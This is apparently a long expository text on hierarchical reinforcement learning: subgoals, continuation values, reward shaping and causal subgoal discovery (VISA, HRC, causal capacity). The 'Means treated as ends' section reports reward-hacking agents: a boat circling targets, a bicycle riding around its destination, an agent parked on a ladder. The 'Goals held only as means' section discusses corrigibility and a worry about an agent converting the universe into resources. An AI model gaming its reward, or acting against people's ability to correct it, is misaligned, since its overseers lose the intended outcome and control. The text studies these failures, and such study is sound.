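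This reduces to a product if every state in $C$ has the same continuation value. In the key example, the continuation values differ, so it doesn't. A controller whose goal is "get a key" maximizes its chance of getting one, so it goes for the brass key, which it gets with probability 0.95. Its overall probability of success is then 0.57 instead of 0.72.

The controller is as good as possible at getting a key, and the robot then does the best it can with the key it has, so neither half of the plan is at fault. The condition "have a key" also passes the causal test of the previous section, where the two key states together were a global probability-raising cause. A cause of success can still be a bad instruction because the test compares having a key with the average run, but doesn't identify the better key, which the controller needs in order to choose well.

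Compared with the best plan through $C$, a controller that maximizes its chance of reaching $C$ loses at most that chance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest continuation values in $C$. For the keys, this bound is 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.19, and the actual loss is 0.15. If the two keys opened the door with probabilities 0.8 and 0.79, the loss could not exceed 0.01, and "get a key" would be a good intermediate goal.

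Whether a subgoal is one state or many depends on the model. "Holding the steel key" is a single state in the locked room because the model leaves out the robot's battery. If the model included the battery, the phrase would cover one state for each level of charge, and some levels might be too low for the robot to reach the door.

The same difficulty comes up when engineers check large systems piece by piece. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, study MDPs built from parts with several exits. In one of their examples, one policy reaches the first exit with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.4, while another reaches them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The first policy is better if the second exit is worth more than a third as much as the first, but the exits' values can't be determined from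 the part alone.

They address this by keeping every policy that might turn out to be best. These policies form a Pareto curve, along which the agent cannot improve its chance of reaching one exit without lowering its chance of reaching another. The exact curve can involve an exponential number of policies, so Watanabe and colleagues enclose it between an upper and a lower estimate, each built from a few policies. Their method handles models with billions of states and still guarantees its error bounds. For the robot, the curve runs from getting the steel key with probability 0.9 to getting the brass key with probability 0.95. The curve fully describes how well the robot can get a key, but the description is no longer short.

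Another remedy is to give each exit its own subproblem. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) does this in a grid of four rooms, where a higher level chooses whether the agent aims for one of the doors or for the goal. In the locked room, the higher level would compare "get the steel key" at 0.72 with "get the brass key" at 0.57 and choose correctly. But when chance affects which exit the agent reaches, the best policy may be a compromise between exits, and the higher level cannot choose it if no subproblem produces it. Suppose the example of Watanabe and colleagues had a third policy that reached the exits with probabilities 0.28 and 0.35. If both exits led to certain success, this policy would be the best of the three at 0.63, although it is not the best at reaching either exit.

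### Passing back the continuation values

The direct fix is to reward the first controller according to the value of each key. If the reward is 0.8 for arriving with the steel key and 0.6 for arriving with the brass key, the expected rewards are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the controller takes the steel key.

The drawback is that the two halves now depend on each other. If the lock wears so that the steel key works only 60% of the time, the steel plan has a value of 0.54 and the controller should switch to brass, even though picking up keys works as before. A controller told to get the steel key would still do so optimally, and only the higher-level choice between plans would need to change.

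Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, describe this as a dilemma. A subroutine that ignores the values of its exits may behave badly, but one that represents them has to keep track of everything that matters later, which could be the whole state of the world. In their algorithm, the parent routine passes the subroutine a value for each exit when calling it, so the subroutine does not have to learn those values itself. They also identify cases where the subroutine doesn't need the values. If a taxi's navigation routine always ends at the passenger's location with everything else unchanged, the exit value is the same for every route and cannot affect the choice. If the state also includes the taxi's fuel level, the exit value can differ between routes, because the route affects how much fuel is left.

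They conclude that a child needs exit values only for things that matter to the parent and that the child can affect. This is also a good rule for describing a subgoal. The type of key belongs in the description because it affects whether the door opens and the robot can choose it. The description can leave out the colour of the key ring, which has no effect on the door, and the weather, which the robot can't change.

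### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Dietterich names the two standards that the robot's controllers meet. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest reward of all policies that fit the given hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it and regardless of why the agent is carrying out the subtask.

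If the window works with probability 0.85, the best plan doesn't fit the hierarchy "get a key, then open the door" at all.

| Standard | What the robot does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Recursively optimal | Takes the brass key | 0.57 |
| Hierarchically optimal | Takes the steel key | 0.72 |
| Optimal without the hierarchy | Climbs through the window | 0.85 |

The difference between 0.57 and 0.72 is the value lost because the first subtask does not distinguish between the keys. The difference between 0.72 and 0.85 is the value lost by requiring a key. Passing back continuation values recovers only the first loss. Jonsson and colleagues describe the second loss as commonly accepted, and their results show how accepting it can help. They prove an upper limit on the number of practice runs needed, under two conditions that link the quality of the subtask solutions to the accuracy of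 the higher-level model. When rewards are sparse, this limit is lower than the limit for a comparable method without a hierarchy by a factor equal to the number of higher-level states, such as rooms.

Dietterich's example has two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot receives a reward of −1 for each move, and its goal is in the right-hand room, 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The subtask "leave the left room" gives both doors the same value, so the robot uses the nearer one. From a square 3 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower, it takes 8 moves to reach the goal when 5 would do. If the programmer gives the upper door a value of −2 and the lower door −6, the robot chooses correctly from every square.

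Dietterich discusses a method by Dean and Lin for finding the exit values this approach requires. It starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, calculates what each exit is worth under the resulting plan, and repeats. It always ends with a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly may take as long as solving the whole problem directly. In the locked room, an initial guess that both keys are worth 1 leads to the brass key. The next round uses values of 0.8 and 0.6 and settles on the steel key.

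Ignoring the exits makes a subtask's policy easier to reuse. "Leave the left room by the nearest door" works wherever the goal is, because it depends only on the robot's position. A hierarchically optimal version also depends on the goal's location and may have to change whenever the goal moves. In one of Dietterich's experiments, a hierarchical learner that ignored irrelevant details in each subtask learned about three times as fast as an ordinary one, but the ordinary learner's final policy was about one action shorter on average. Marthi and colleagues found a similar small loss in their taxi problem, where the recursively optimal taxi was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places because it counted the fare but ignored where the trip would leave it.

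The same trade-off applies to explanations. "It gets a key" is shorter than "it gets the steel key" and covers more situations, but a listener who acted on it would incur the loss of 0.15. Ties can increase the loss. If the controller could pick up either key with probability 0.9, "get a key" would allow either choice, and the chance of success would be 0.72 with the steel key or 0.54 with the brass one.

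### Rewarding the intermediate state

Many engineers give a learning agent a reward for reaching a subgoal, because a reward that comes only at the end of a long task is hard to find. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, work out when this speeds up planning. They study synchronous value iteration, which starts every state at a value of 0 and applies the Bellman equation to all states at once in each round. If only the goal carries a reward, information about it spreads backwards by one step per round. A start state 8 steps from the goal has a value of 0 until round 8, so the planner has no basis for choosing an action there before then.

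Rewards can also be placed on intermediate states that every route must visit in a fixed order. The agent then only has to learn the way from each state to the next reward, so the number of rounds falls from the length of the whole route to the length of its longest leg. In the paper's example, it falls from 8 to 3, and the agent still takes the shortest path.

When different routes pass through different subgoals, an agent rewarded at each subgoal may learn faster but go for the nearest reward instead of taking the shortest route to the goal. In a maze with four doors, Zhai and colleagues gave an agent 2 points for each key it picked up and each door it opened. With 10 points for reaching the goal, the agent settled on a 24-step route that passed more keys and doors. With 1,000 points, it came close to the shortest route of 12 steps. Learning was still much faster with intermediate rewards.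 In a maze with three doors, 90 of 100 agents that received them reached the goal after 40 training episodes, compared with 3 of 100 that did not.

The proofs cover only deterministic MDPs in which the agent can visit each rewarded state at most once per run. Permanently picking up a key or eating a food pellet in Pac-Man meets this condition, but staying alive does not. When Zhai and colleagues rewarded a Pac-Man agent for food alone, it won 98.4% of its games after 2,500 episodes. Adding a reward for each step survived reduced this to 12.9%, because the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost.

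They also construct a case in which planning never succeeds. The goal is worth 10, an intermediate state is worth 100 on every visit, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying at the intermediate state forever is worth 100 + 90 + 81 + … = 1,000, so the agent never leaves. For an agent one step from the goal, any intermediate reward above 1 per visit would have the same effect.

Hierarchies can produce endless loops even without such rewards. Suppose the robot in Dietterich's two-room maze can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Dietterich warns that the robot will usually leave by the nearest door, the next subtask will bring it back, and this cycle will repeat forever. He fixes this by counting only reaching the goal as success for that subtask.

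The one-visit assumption prevents loops, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. Suppose the robot in the locked room gets a single bonus $b$ for picking up either key. The steel plan is then worth $0.72 + 0.9b$ and the brass plan $0.57 + 0.95b$. If $b$ is more than 3, the brass plan looks better, so a large enough bonus causes the "get a key" mistake again.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

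$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent that moves to a state with a higher potential gains, and it pays the gain back when it leaves. Over a run of $n$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If final states have a potential of 0, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent did on the way. Every policy's score shifts by this same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Without discounting, a robot that picks up a key, drops it and picks it up again earns the potential, loses it and earns it again, so the detour adds no shaping reward.

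The table compares an ordinary one-off bonus of 5 for either key with a potential of 5, where the start has a potential of 0.

| Plan | No extra reward | Bonus of 5 | Potential of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel key | 0.72 | 5.22 | 0.72 |
| Brass key | 0.57 | 5.32 | 0.57 |
| Window | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bonus makes the brass key look best. The potential doesn't change the robot's total reward, because the robot loses the 5 points again when it tries the door. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make the agent choose a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

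Good potentials still help an agent learn, and the ideal potential is the continuation value. Suppose $\Phi$ is 0.72 at the start, 0.8 with the steel key, 0.6 with the brass key and 0 at the end. The expected reward on the first step, including the real reward for the box, is then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.72 = 0 for the steel key, −0.15 for the brass key and −0.22 for the window. These are the losses from choosing each action. A robot that looks only one step ahead now makes the right choice, because the potential already accounts for later rewards. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem.

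A rough guess is safe in the long run, but it can mislead the agent for a while. Wiewiora (2011) explains why by proving that shaping with a potential is equivalent to starting the learner with suitable estimates of its actions' values. Learning then corrects these estimates like any others.

Many engineers do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler direct rewards. Zhai and colleagues also consider suitable potentials hard to construct and one-off subgoal rewards easier to use. Going without the guarantee is reasonable when the designer can check that the agent cannot collect a reward twice and that the final reward is large enough to outweigh the detours.

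### Means treated as ends

Designers have often missed such loops. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles hitting the same targets and never finished a lap. In another case, an agent steering a bicycle earned rewards for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride around it indefinitely.

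Their own argument is about how small such an error can be and still do serious harm. They describe an MDP with three states. In the common state the agent earns 0, and when it tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$ per step. It then reaches the instrumental state, where it earns −1 per step and can stay indefinitely. From there it can move to the terminal goal, earn a large reward $M$ and return to the common state. The score is the average reward per step.

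With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent will stay at that state forever. Under this mistaken reward, staying earns 5 per step, while the cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The agent's true reward for staying is −1 per step, the worst result possible in this MDP.

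Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the value of a state under the best policy, and $\beta$ is more than 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed $\beta$, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The example has two features that they expect to be dangerous in general: the agent can't return often to the states with high rewards, and it can easily stay in a state that is valuable only because of where it leads.

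This sort of error can arise even when the designer is careful. One common method learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behavior, and assumes they choose the clip containing more reward. But people also care about what a clip leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, the method learns $V$ plus a constant instead of $r$. Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy (2025) presents this as the three-state example in a real game in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*.

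The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real settings. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short periods of restraint and never moves on to a cure. In the locked room, a small bonus for the steel key would do no harm, because there is no state where the robot can linger and no reward it could come back for.

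The example also shows why the form of the reward matters more than the choice of subgoal. If the designer used the value of the instrumental state as a potential, staying there would earn $\Phi(z) - \Phi(z) = 0$ extra per step, and the agent would move on. The harm comes from repeatedly rewarding the agent for being in a position that is valuable only if the agent uses it.

### Goals held only as means

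In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell reach a more hopeful conclusion about intermediate goals. They imagine someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. Getting cocoa becomes a subgoal with unstated limits. The baker must not melt the oven or break the eggs while getting cocoa, because the cake needs both, but has no reason to protect the oven once the cake is done.

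Wentworth and Lorell extend this to a restaurant chef who doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow. The chef should avoid wasting anything that future dishes might need and put the eggs where the other chefs can find them. They liken this behavior to corrigibility, the property of an AI system that doesn't obstruct people who want to correct or redirect it. They suggest building agents whose goals are all of this restrained kind, with no terminal goal.

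The part about the cake follows from the decomposition. "Have cocoa" is a condition that covers many states, some with a working oven and some without. The continuation value is 0 in the states where the oven has melted, so a planner that receives these values will avoid damaging the oven. In the locked room, suppose the robot could get the steel key with probability 0.98 by yanking it from its hook, but this would bend the key, and a bent key opened the door only half the time. A controller told to get the key by any means would yank it and succeed with probability 0.49. A controller given the continuation values would take it gently and succeed with probability 0.72. The unstated limits are real, but they come from the values passed back rather than from the instruction to get the key.

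These values give the robot a reason to preserve only what the final goal needs. If knocking over a vase raised the chance of getting the key from 0.9 to 0.91, a robot that cared only about the box would knock it over. The restaurant argument adds uncertainty about future tasks. Suppose there were a 10% chance that somebody would next ask for the vase, and that the robot could always fetch it if it was intact. The robot would then complete 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82 tasks on average if it left the vase alone and 0.728 if it broke it, so it would leave the vase alone as long as its objective included the other person's request.

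One commenter on the essay objects that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and sees no reason why an agent that pursued only generally useful things would respect anyone with different goals. The commenter expects such an agent to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. One reply is that the agent would build these only in ways that didn't interfere with the subgoals that most other goals require. The commenter then points out that an agent with no final goal can't check its subgoals against one. The alternative is to restrict the agent to local and reversible changes. Whether one set of restrictions would suit many different goals is an open question.

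The two arguments are compatible because they start from different agents. In the three-state example, an agent that valued the instrumental state only as a means would leave it at once. Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning rewards can produce an agent that values the state for itself. Wentworth and Lorell propose training systems to work alongside many others on shared tasks, hoping to produce the first kind of agent, but they report no experiment. For now, the evidence from *Montezuma's Revenge* is a reason not to assume that an agent trained to reach a subgoal will treat it as a means.

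## Learning which intermediate goals depend on which

In the locked room, each route has at most one intermediate state. Longer tasks have many, and some depend on others. For example, an agent may need a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and it needs wood and stone to make the pickaxe. An engineer could write these dependencies by hand, but several methods find them automatically. Most describe a state by variables such as "has wood" and "has a pickaxe", learn which variables influence which, and use changes in the variables as intermediate goals.

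Describing states with variables makes the problem much smaller. Twenty yes-or-no variables can describe more than a million states, but there are only 20 variables to change and at most 380 arrows between them. Named variables also provide names for the intermediate goals.

### VISA: a graph from a known model

Jonsson and Barto introduced the VISA (Variable Influence Structure Analysis) algorithm in 2005 and described it in full a year later in *Causal Graph Based Decomposition of Factored MDPs* (2006). In one of their examples, a robot fetches coffee from a shop for a user in an office. Six yes-or-no variables describe the 64 states: whether the robot is in the office, whether it has an umbrella, whether it is wet, whether it has coffee, whether the user has coffee, and whether it is raining. The robot can move between the office and the shop, buy coffee, get an umbrella or deliver coffee,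 and any of these actions can fail. It earns a reward of 0.9 whenever the user has coffee and 0.1 whenever the robot is dry.

VISA needs a dynamic Bayesian network for each action, which is a diagram with the variables before the action on the left and after it on the right. An arrow means that the variable on the left affects the one on the right, and a table gives the probability of each resulting value. In the network for "go", the arrows into "wet" come from "wet", "raining" and "has an umbrella". A dry robot that walks through rain without an umbrella gets wet with probability 0.8.

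VISA combines these networks into one causal graph, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first affects the second under at least one action. If two variables influence each other, VISA treats them as a single variable, because the agent can't plan a change in one without considering the other. It then looks for every condition in which some action can change a variable.

| Condition | Action | Possible change |
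|---|---|---|
| None | Go | The robot changes places |
| In the shop | Buy coffee | The robot has coffee |
| In the office | Get umbrella | The robot has an umbrella |
| In the office | Deliver coffee | The robot no longer has coffee |
| In the office with coffee | Deliver coffee | The user has coffee |
| Raining and no umbrella | Go | The robot is wet |

For each row with a condition, VISA creates an option, which is an extended action with its own starting states, policy and stopping rule. The option brings about the condition and then takes the action. For instance, to get coffee, the robot goes to the shop and buys some. While learning this option, the robot can ignore the rain, because rain doesn't affect the robot's location or whether it can buy coffee.

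Ignoring irrelevant variables lets VISA treat many states alike. In the coffee task, its policies together distinguish 20 groups of states, while SPUDD, a planner that uses the same networks without a hierarchy, needs 48. VISA distinguishes 106 groups to SPUDD's 525 in a taxi task with 600 states, and 2,620 to 4,550 in a factory task with about 130,000 states. The two methods took similar amounts of time, though VISA seems to have reached a slightly worse policy in the factory task. Jonsson and Barto acknowledge that their hierarchy can guarantee at best recursive optimality, the weaker of the two standards in the previous section.

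VISA's subgoals are changes that the agent can make and that matter to the task, including harmful ones. For example, VISA creates an option for getting wet because wetness affects the reward, even though getting wet is never useful to the robot. The top level then has to learn not to choose that option.

The options do not depend on the reward, so the robot could reuse them if its user wanted something else. The main limitation is that somebody has to supply the networks, which already contain the effects of every action.

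### CDHRL: a graph learned by acting

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement with a method called CDHRL, which still starts from a list of variables but learns the arrows between them. Its subgoals are to increase or decrease a variable. Once the agent has learned to make stone pickaxes, it can vary how many it has and find that the number affects its chance of getting iron ore. It then trains to get iron ore, uses that skill to look for more arrows, and repeats the process until it finds none.

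This matters most when rewards are rare. An agent that acts at random may never hold a pickaxe long enough to learn what it is for. But whenever a CDHRL agent gains control of new variables, it starts experimenting with all of them instead of focusing on those most likely to lead to the final goal.

### HRC: AND and OR subgoals

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose more carefully what to experiment with. Their method, HRC, also uses a simple model of how subgoals combine. A subgoal's parents are the subgoals with arrows pointing to it. An AND subgoal requires all its parents, and an OR subgoal requires at least one.

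A pickaxe made from wood and stone is an AND subgoal. In the locked room, opening the door is an OR subgoal whose parents are the two keys. If the robot also needed a trolley to move the box, having the box would be an AND subgoal with the open door and the trolley as parents.

This graph doesn't show probabilities, so the arrows for the steel and brass keys look the same even though the steel key opens the door more often. Some tasks also need extra variables before they fit the model. If the robot can climb through the window, it can get the box without opening the door, so the modeller has to add a subgoal such as "at the window" as an alternative to the door.

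HRC keeps two sets of subgoals. The controllable set holds those that the agent can already achieve but has not yet experimented with. The intervention set holds those that it achieves on purpose to see what they make possible. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Try to learn every subgoal from scratch. Put those that the agent masters, which need no other subgoal first, in the controllable set.
2. Move one subgoal from the controllable set to the intervention set.
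3. Play many runs. In each run, pursue the subgoals in the intervention set in random order, take random actions for a while after achieving each one, and record what happens.
4. Use these records to estimate the parents of each subgoal.
5. List the new subgoals whose estimated parents are all in the intervention set.
6. Train the agent on the subgoals in this list, add those it masters to the controllable set, and go back to step 2.

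The loop ends when the final goal enters the intervention set or the controllable set is empty.

### A small crafting task

Khorasani and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a craftsman who can move, pick things up and craft, and who gets a reward only for making a pickaxe. The craftsman knows which objects exist but not what is needed to make a pickaxe.

| Stage | Controllable set afterwards | Intervention set afterwards | What the craftsman learns |
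|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Wood, stone | Empty | How to get wood and how to get stone |
| Round 1 | Wood | Stone | Having stone does not seem to lead to anything new |
| Round 2 | Pickaxe | Stone, wood | A pickaxe needs both, and how to make one |
| Round 3 | Empty | Stone, wood, pickaxe | Nothing new, because the final goal is already within reach |

Suppose that in a run of random play the craftsman picks up wood with probability 0.1 and stone with probability 0.1, independently, and that with both he crafts a pickaxe with probability 0.1. Random play then produces a pickaxe in one run out of 1,000. If the craftsman can already fetch wood and stone at will, he makes a pickaxe in about one run out of ten, so there are soon enough successes on record to learn that a pickaxe requires wood and stone.

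To estimate the parents of a subgoal, HRC fits a weighted sum. Let $X_j$ be 1 if the agent has achieved subgoal $j$ and 0 otherwise. The fitted rule predicts that the agent can achieve the new subgoal if

$$\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j X_j > 0.$$

For the pickaxe, weights of 1 for wood and stone with $\beta_0 = -1.5$ work, because the sum is positive only if both are present. Changing $\beta_0$ to −0.5 would turn the rule into an OR. The fit minimizes prediction errors plus a penalty for each nonzero weight, and this penalty removes irrelevant variables. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in a model where noise reverses each outcome with a probability below one half, the variables with positive weights are the parents if the penalty is small enough.

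Some parents are impossible to detect. Suppose a sword needs wood and a workbench, and the workbench itself needs wood. HRC assumes that a subgoal stays achieved once the agent has achieved it, so every record with a workbench also counts as having wood, and we can't tell from the records whether the sword needs wood directly. Under that assumption, leaving out the arrow from wood to sword does no harm, because the agent will have gathered wood for the workbench anyway. But if building the workbench uses up the wood, an agent that follows the graph will arrive at the workbench without wood for the sword.

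### Choosing what to experiment with next

A large game has many subgoals that lead nowhere useful, so the choice in step 2 can save a lot of training. One of HRC's rules picks the subgoal with the largest estimated causal effect on the final goal:

$$E[X_{\text{final}} \mid do(X_i = 1)] - E[X_{\text{final}} \mid do(X_i = 0)].$$

The agent can calculate this without playing the game. It runs its learned model forward for 20 steps with $X_i$ fixed at 1, does the same with $X_i$ fixed at 0, and compares how often it achieves the final goal in each case.

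The rule can miss what an AND subgoal depends on. If the simulated craftsman has no wood, adding stone does not help to make a pickaxe, so the estimated effect of stone is 0. The same is true of wood without stone. Khorasani and colleagues also describe a hybrid rule that tests sets of subgoals together and would detect the joint effect of wood and stone. However, the number of sets grows quickly with the number of subgoals, and ten controllable subgoals form 1,023 sets.

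Another rule borrows from A*, a standard method for finding short paths. It adds the training needed to reach a subgoal to an estimate of the training then needed to reach the final goal, and picks the subgoal with the lowest total. The training needed for each step depends on how many new subgoals the agent would have to learn to reach. This rule suits OR subgoals, where the agent needs only one route and can take the one that requires the least training, while the causal-effect rule suits AND subgoals, where the agent needs every parent. If the estimates are accurate and some further conditions hold, each rule minimizes training in tasks that contain only the kind of subgoal it suits.

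### How much a good choice saves

Khorasani and colleagues measure the amount of training by the number of steps the agent takes in the environment. Rounds take more steps as the intervention set grows, because in every run the agent has to achieve the subgoals in that set again. In their analysis of trees, where each subgoal has one parent and leads to $b$ others, the number of steps in a round that starts with $k$ subgoals in the set is proportional to $k + 2$.

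Consider a tree of 1,093 subgoals in seven levels, where each subgoal above the bottom level leads to three others and the final goal is at the bottom. An agent that always chooses correctly experiments only with the seven subgoals on the path to the final goal, which takes 2 + 3 + … + 8 = 35 units of experimentation. An agent that chooses at random and goes through 500 subgoals before reaching the final goal needs 125,750 units.

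For $n$ subgoals, the general bounds are as follows, leaving out constant factors.

| Structure | Targeted choice costs at most | Random choice costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | $b \log^2 n$ | $b\, n^2$ |
| Sparse random graph | $n^{4/3 + 2c/3} \log n$ | $n^2$ |

In the random graph, the subgoals are in a fixed order, and each has an arrow to each later one with probability $c \log(n)/(n-1)$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. The advantage is greater when there are fewer arrows. The exponent in the targeted bound is 1.4 when $c = 0.1$, but it rises towards 2 as $c$ approaches 1, and at that point there is no saving in the bounds.

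The proofs assume that the agent correctly identifies which subgoals have become reachable, that it masters each of them, and that it needs about the same number of steps between any two subgoals. They also assume that every subgoal on a path to the final goal has a nonzero estimated effect on that goal. This last assumption is hard to meet early in training, when the agent may never have seen the final goal and its model may contain no path to it. The ranking then has little information to use at the stage when good advice would help the most.

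In simulations, Khorasani and colleagues generated 100 random graphs of each size, randomly made each subgoal AND or OR, and ran each method ten times on each graph. They allowed errors in finding new arrows, with fewer errors in later rounds. Both rules still needed less training than random choice, especially in sparse graphs.

### Results in Minecraft

They also tested HRC in 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of the game in which the agent gathers resources and crafts items but earns a reward only for the final goal. The table gives the average time each method needed to reach the goal in half of its runs.

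| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| HRC with targeted choice | 33.7 |
| HRC with random choice | 38.1 |
| Two-level learner with useless subgoals removed by hand | 133.8 |
| HAC, which learns several levels of policy at once | 185.5 |
| HER, which relearns from failed runs as if their outcome had been the goal | 249.1 |
| CDHRL | 352.3 |

Both versions of HRC were far faster than the rest, but targeting saved only 4.4 minutes. Most of the gain must come from other parts of the method, including how it estimates the graph. On average, HRC's graphs had 6.0 missing arrows and 6.3 superfluous ones. The estimator that CDHRL uses produced graphs with fewer missing arrows (4.2) but more superfluous ones (15.6). When Khorasani and colleagues put this older estimator into HRC, the agent learned more slowly.

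An unnecessary arrow lengthens training, because HRC waits until all the estimated parents of a subgoal are in the intervention set. It does more harm when the graph is used as an explanation, because readers will believe that the task requires something it does not. An agent can succeed with six such arrows in its graph, so its success rate is weak evidence that the graph is correct.

In CraftWorld, another crafting game, HRC passed a 50% success rate after 5 million steps, while a rival method, SkiLD, needed at least 12 million. The SkiLD figure comes from its published results because Khorasani and colleagues could not reproduce its performance.

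### Causal capacity: places with many ways on

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, look for subgoals without a graph of named variables. They treat a good subgoal as a place where the agent's choice makes a big difference to what comes next. They start from the observation that a turn at a crossroads can change where a traveller ends up, while a step to the left on a one-way street hardly matters.

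They measure the influence of an action $a$ in state $s$ by how much it reduces the uncertainty about the next state $S'$:

$$H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid s, do(a)).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals $\log m$ when there are $m$ equally likely outcomes. The first term is the uncertainty when the agent acts at random, and the second is what remains once it has chosen $a$. Entropy is never negative, so no action can have more influence than the first term. Yu and colleagues call this upper limit the causal capacity of the state:

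$$C(s) = H(S' \mid s).$$

The capacity is log 2 (about 0.69) in a corridor with two ways to go and log 3 (about 1.10) at a junction of three passages. The threshold for a subgoal is log 2.5 in mazes and log 2.8 in simulated houses, so a three-way junction qualifies but a corridor does not.

An agent that moves through continuous space almost never visits the same point twice, so counting how often one point follows another doesn't work. Yu and colleagues instead let the agent wander at random, take the points it visited in a thin ring around a given position, and group them into clusters. The points form two clusters in a corridor and three at a three-way junction, and the cluster sizes serve as estimates of the probabilities. In the middle of a large hall, all the points in the ring form one cluster, so the capacity there is zero.

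The researchers tested the method in two mazes and in two buildings from Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor spaces. One building has a single floor and the other has three. Starting points and destinations were random, so the agent could not memorize a single route. The method chose subgoals at junctions and room entrances, as the researchers had expected. The agent also learned to predict which subgoal to head for from each position, and it received potential-based rewards for progress. Combined with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, the method had a success rate at least 25% higher on average than the alternatives. Training took about 5.1 hours, compared with 2.3 for TD3 alone. Finding the subgoals and learning to predict them took less than 3% of the time.

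Capacity is only an upper limit on the agent's influence, and randomness can raise it just as the agent's choices can. In the locked room, a robot holding either key has no influence over what happens next, because it can only try the door. The steel-key state still has a capacity of about 0.50, because the lock works with probability 0.8. The brass key is worse, but its state has a higher capacity of about 0.67, because a lock that works 60% of the time is harder to predict. This problem does not show up in the mazes and houses, because the agent there mostly ends up where it chooses to go.

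Capacity also does not depend on the final goal. A junction in the cellar scores as high as one on the way to the bathroom, even if the agent is looking for the bathroom. The measure identifies places where a decision is necessary, but the agent still has to learn which of them are on the way to its goal.

### Subgoals that make existing rules more reliable

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) presents an agent whose knowledge consists entirely of readable rules. The agent moves around a grid with items of several types and must pick them up in order of type, so it can take an item of type 3 only after one of type 2. It can sense what is in nearby cells and whether it has just picked something up, but not what it is carrying.

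The agent learns rules from its history, records the share of cases in which each rule held, and chains the rules into policies. One such rule is "if an item of type 3 is in front and I move, I pick it up". It is unreliable, because it fails whenever the agent has not yet picked up an item of type 2.

To find subgoals, the agent takes each description of states it has visited and checks how much more often its best policies reached the goal when it had been in such a state earlier. Suppose it has moved onto a type 3 item 100 times and picked it up 30 times. If it had already collected a type 2 item in exactly those 30 cases, this condition raises the success rate from 0.3 to 1, an improvement of 0.7. In the experiments, an improvement of 0.2 was enough to make a description a subgoal. The agent then adds "has picked up type 2" to its vocabulary, uses it in new rules, and can look for subgoals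 of that subgoal in the same way.

This gives the agent a kind of memory, which it needs more as the chain gets longer. With three item types, an agent limited to a single subgoal did poorly, while an unrestricted agent did well after its first round of learning. That round followed 2,000 random actions. The unrestricted agent's performance still varied a lot, because it had no method for finding items outside its field of view and had to wander until it came across one.

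The rules identify a subgoal and show why it is worth having, since a reader can compare a policy's success rate with and without the condition. The arrows in VISA and HRC don't show how much each dependency matters, so a reader has to find that elsewhere.

### What "causal" means in each method

These methods differ in how they handle the lamp from the earlier section, which lights up whenever the robot takes the steel key. The network supplied to VISA has an arrow from the key to the lamp and none from the lamp to the door, so VISA never treats lighting the lamp as a way to open the door. VISA gets this distinction from whoever drew the network. "Causal" here means that one variable affects the next value of another in a model that VISA assumes is correct.

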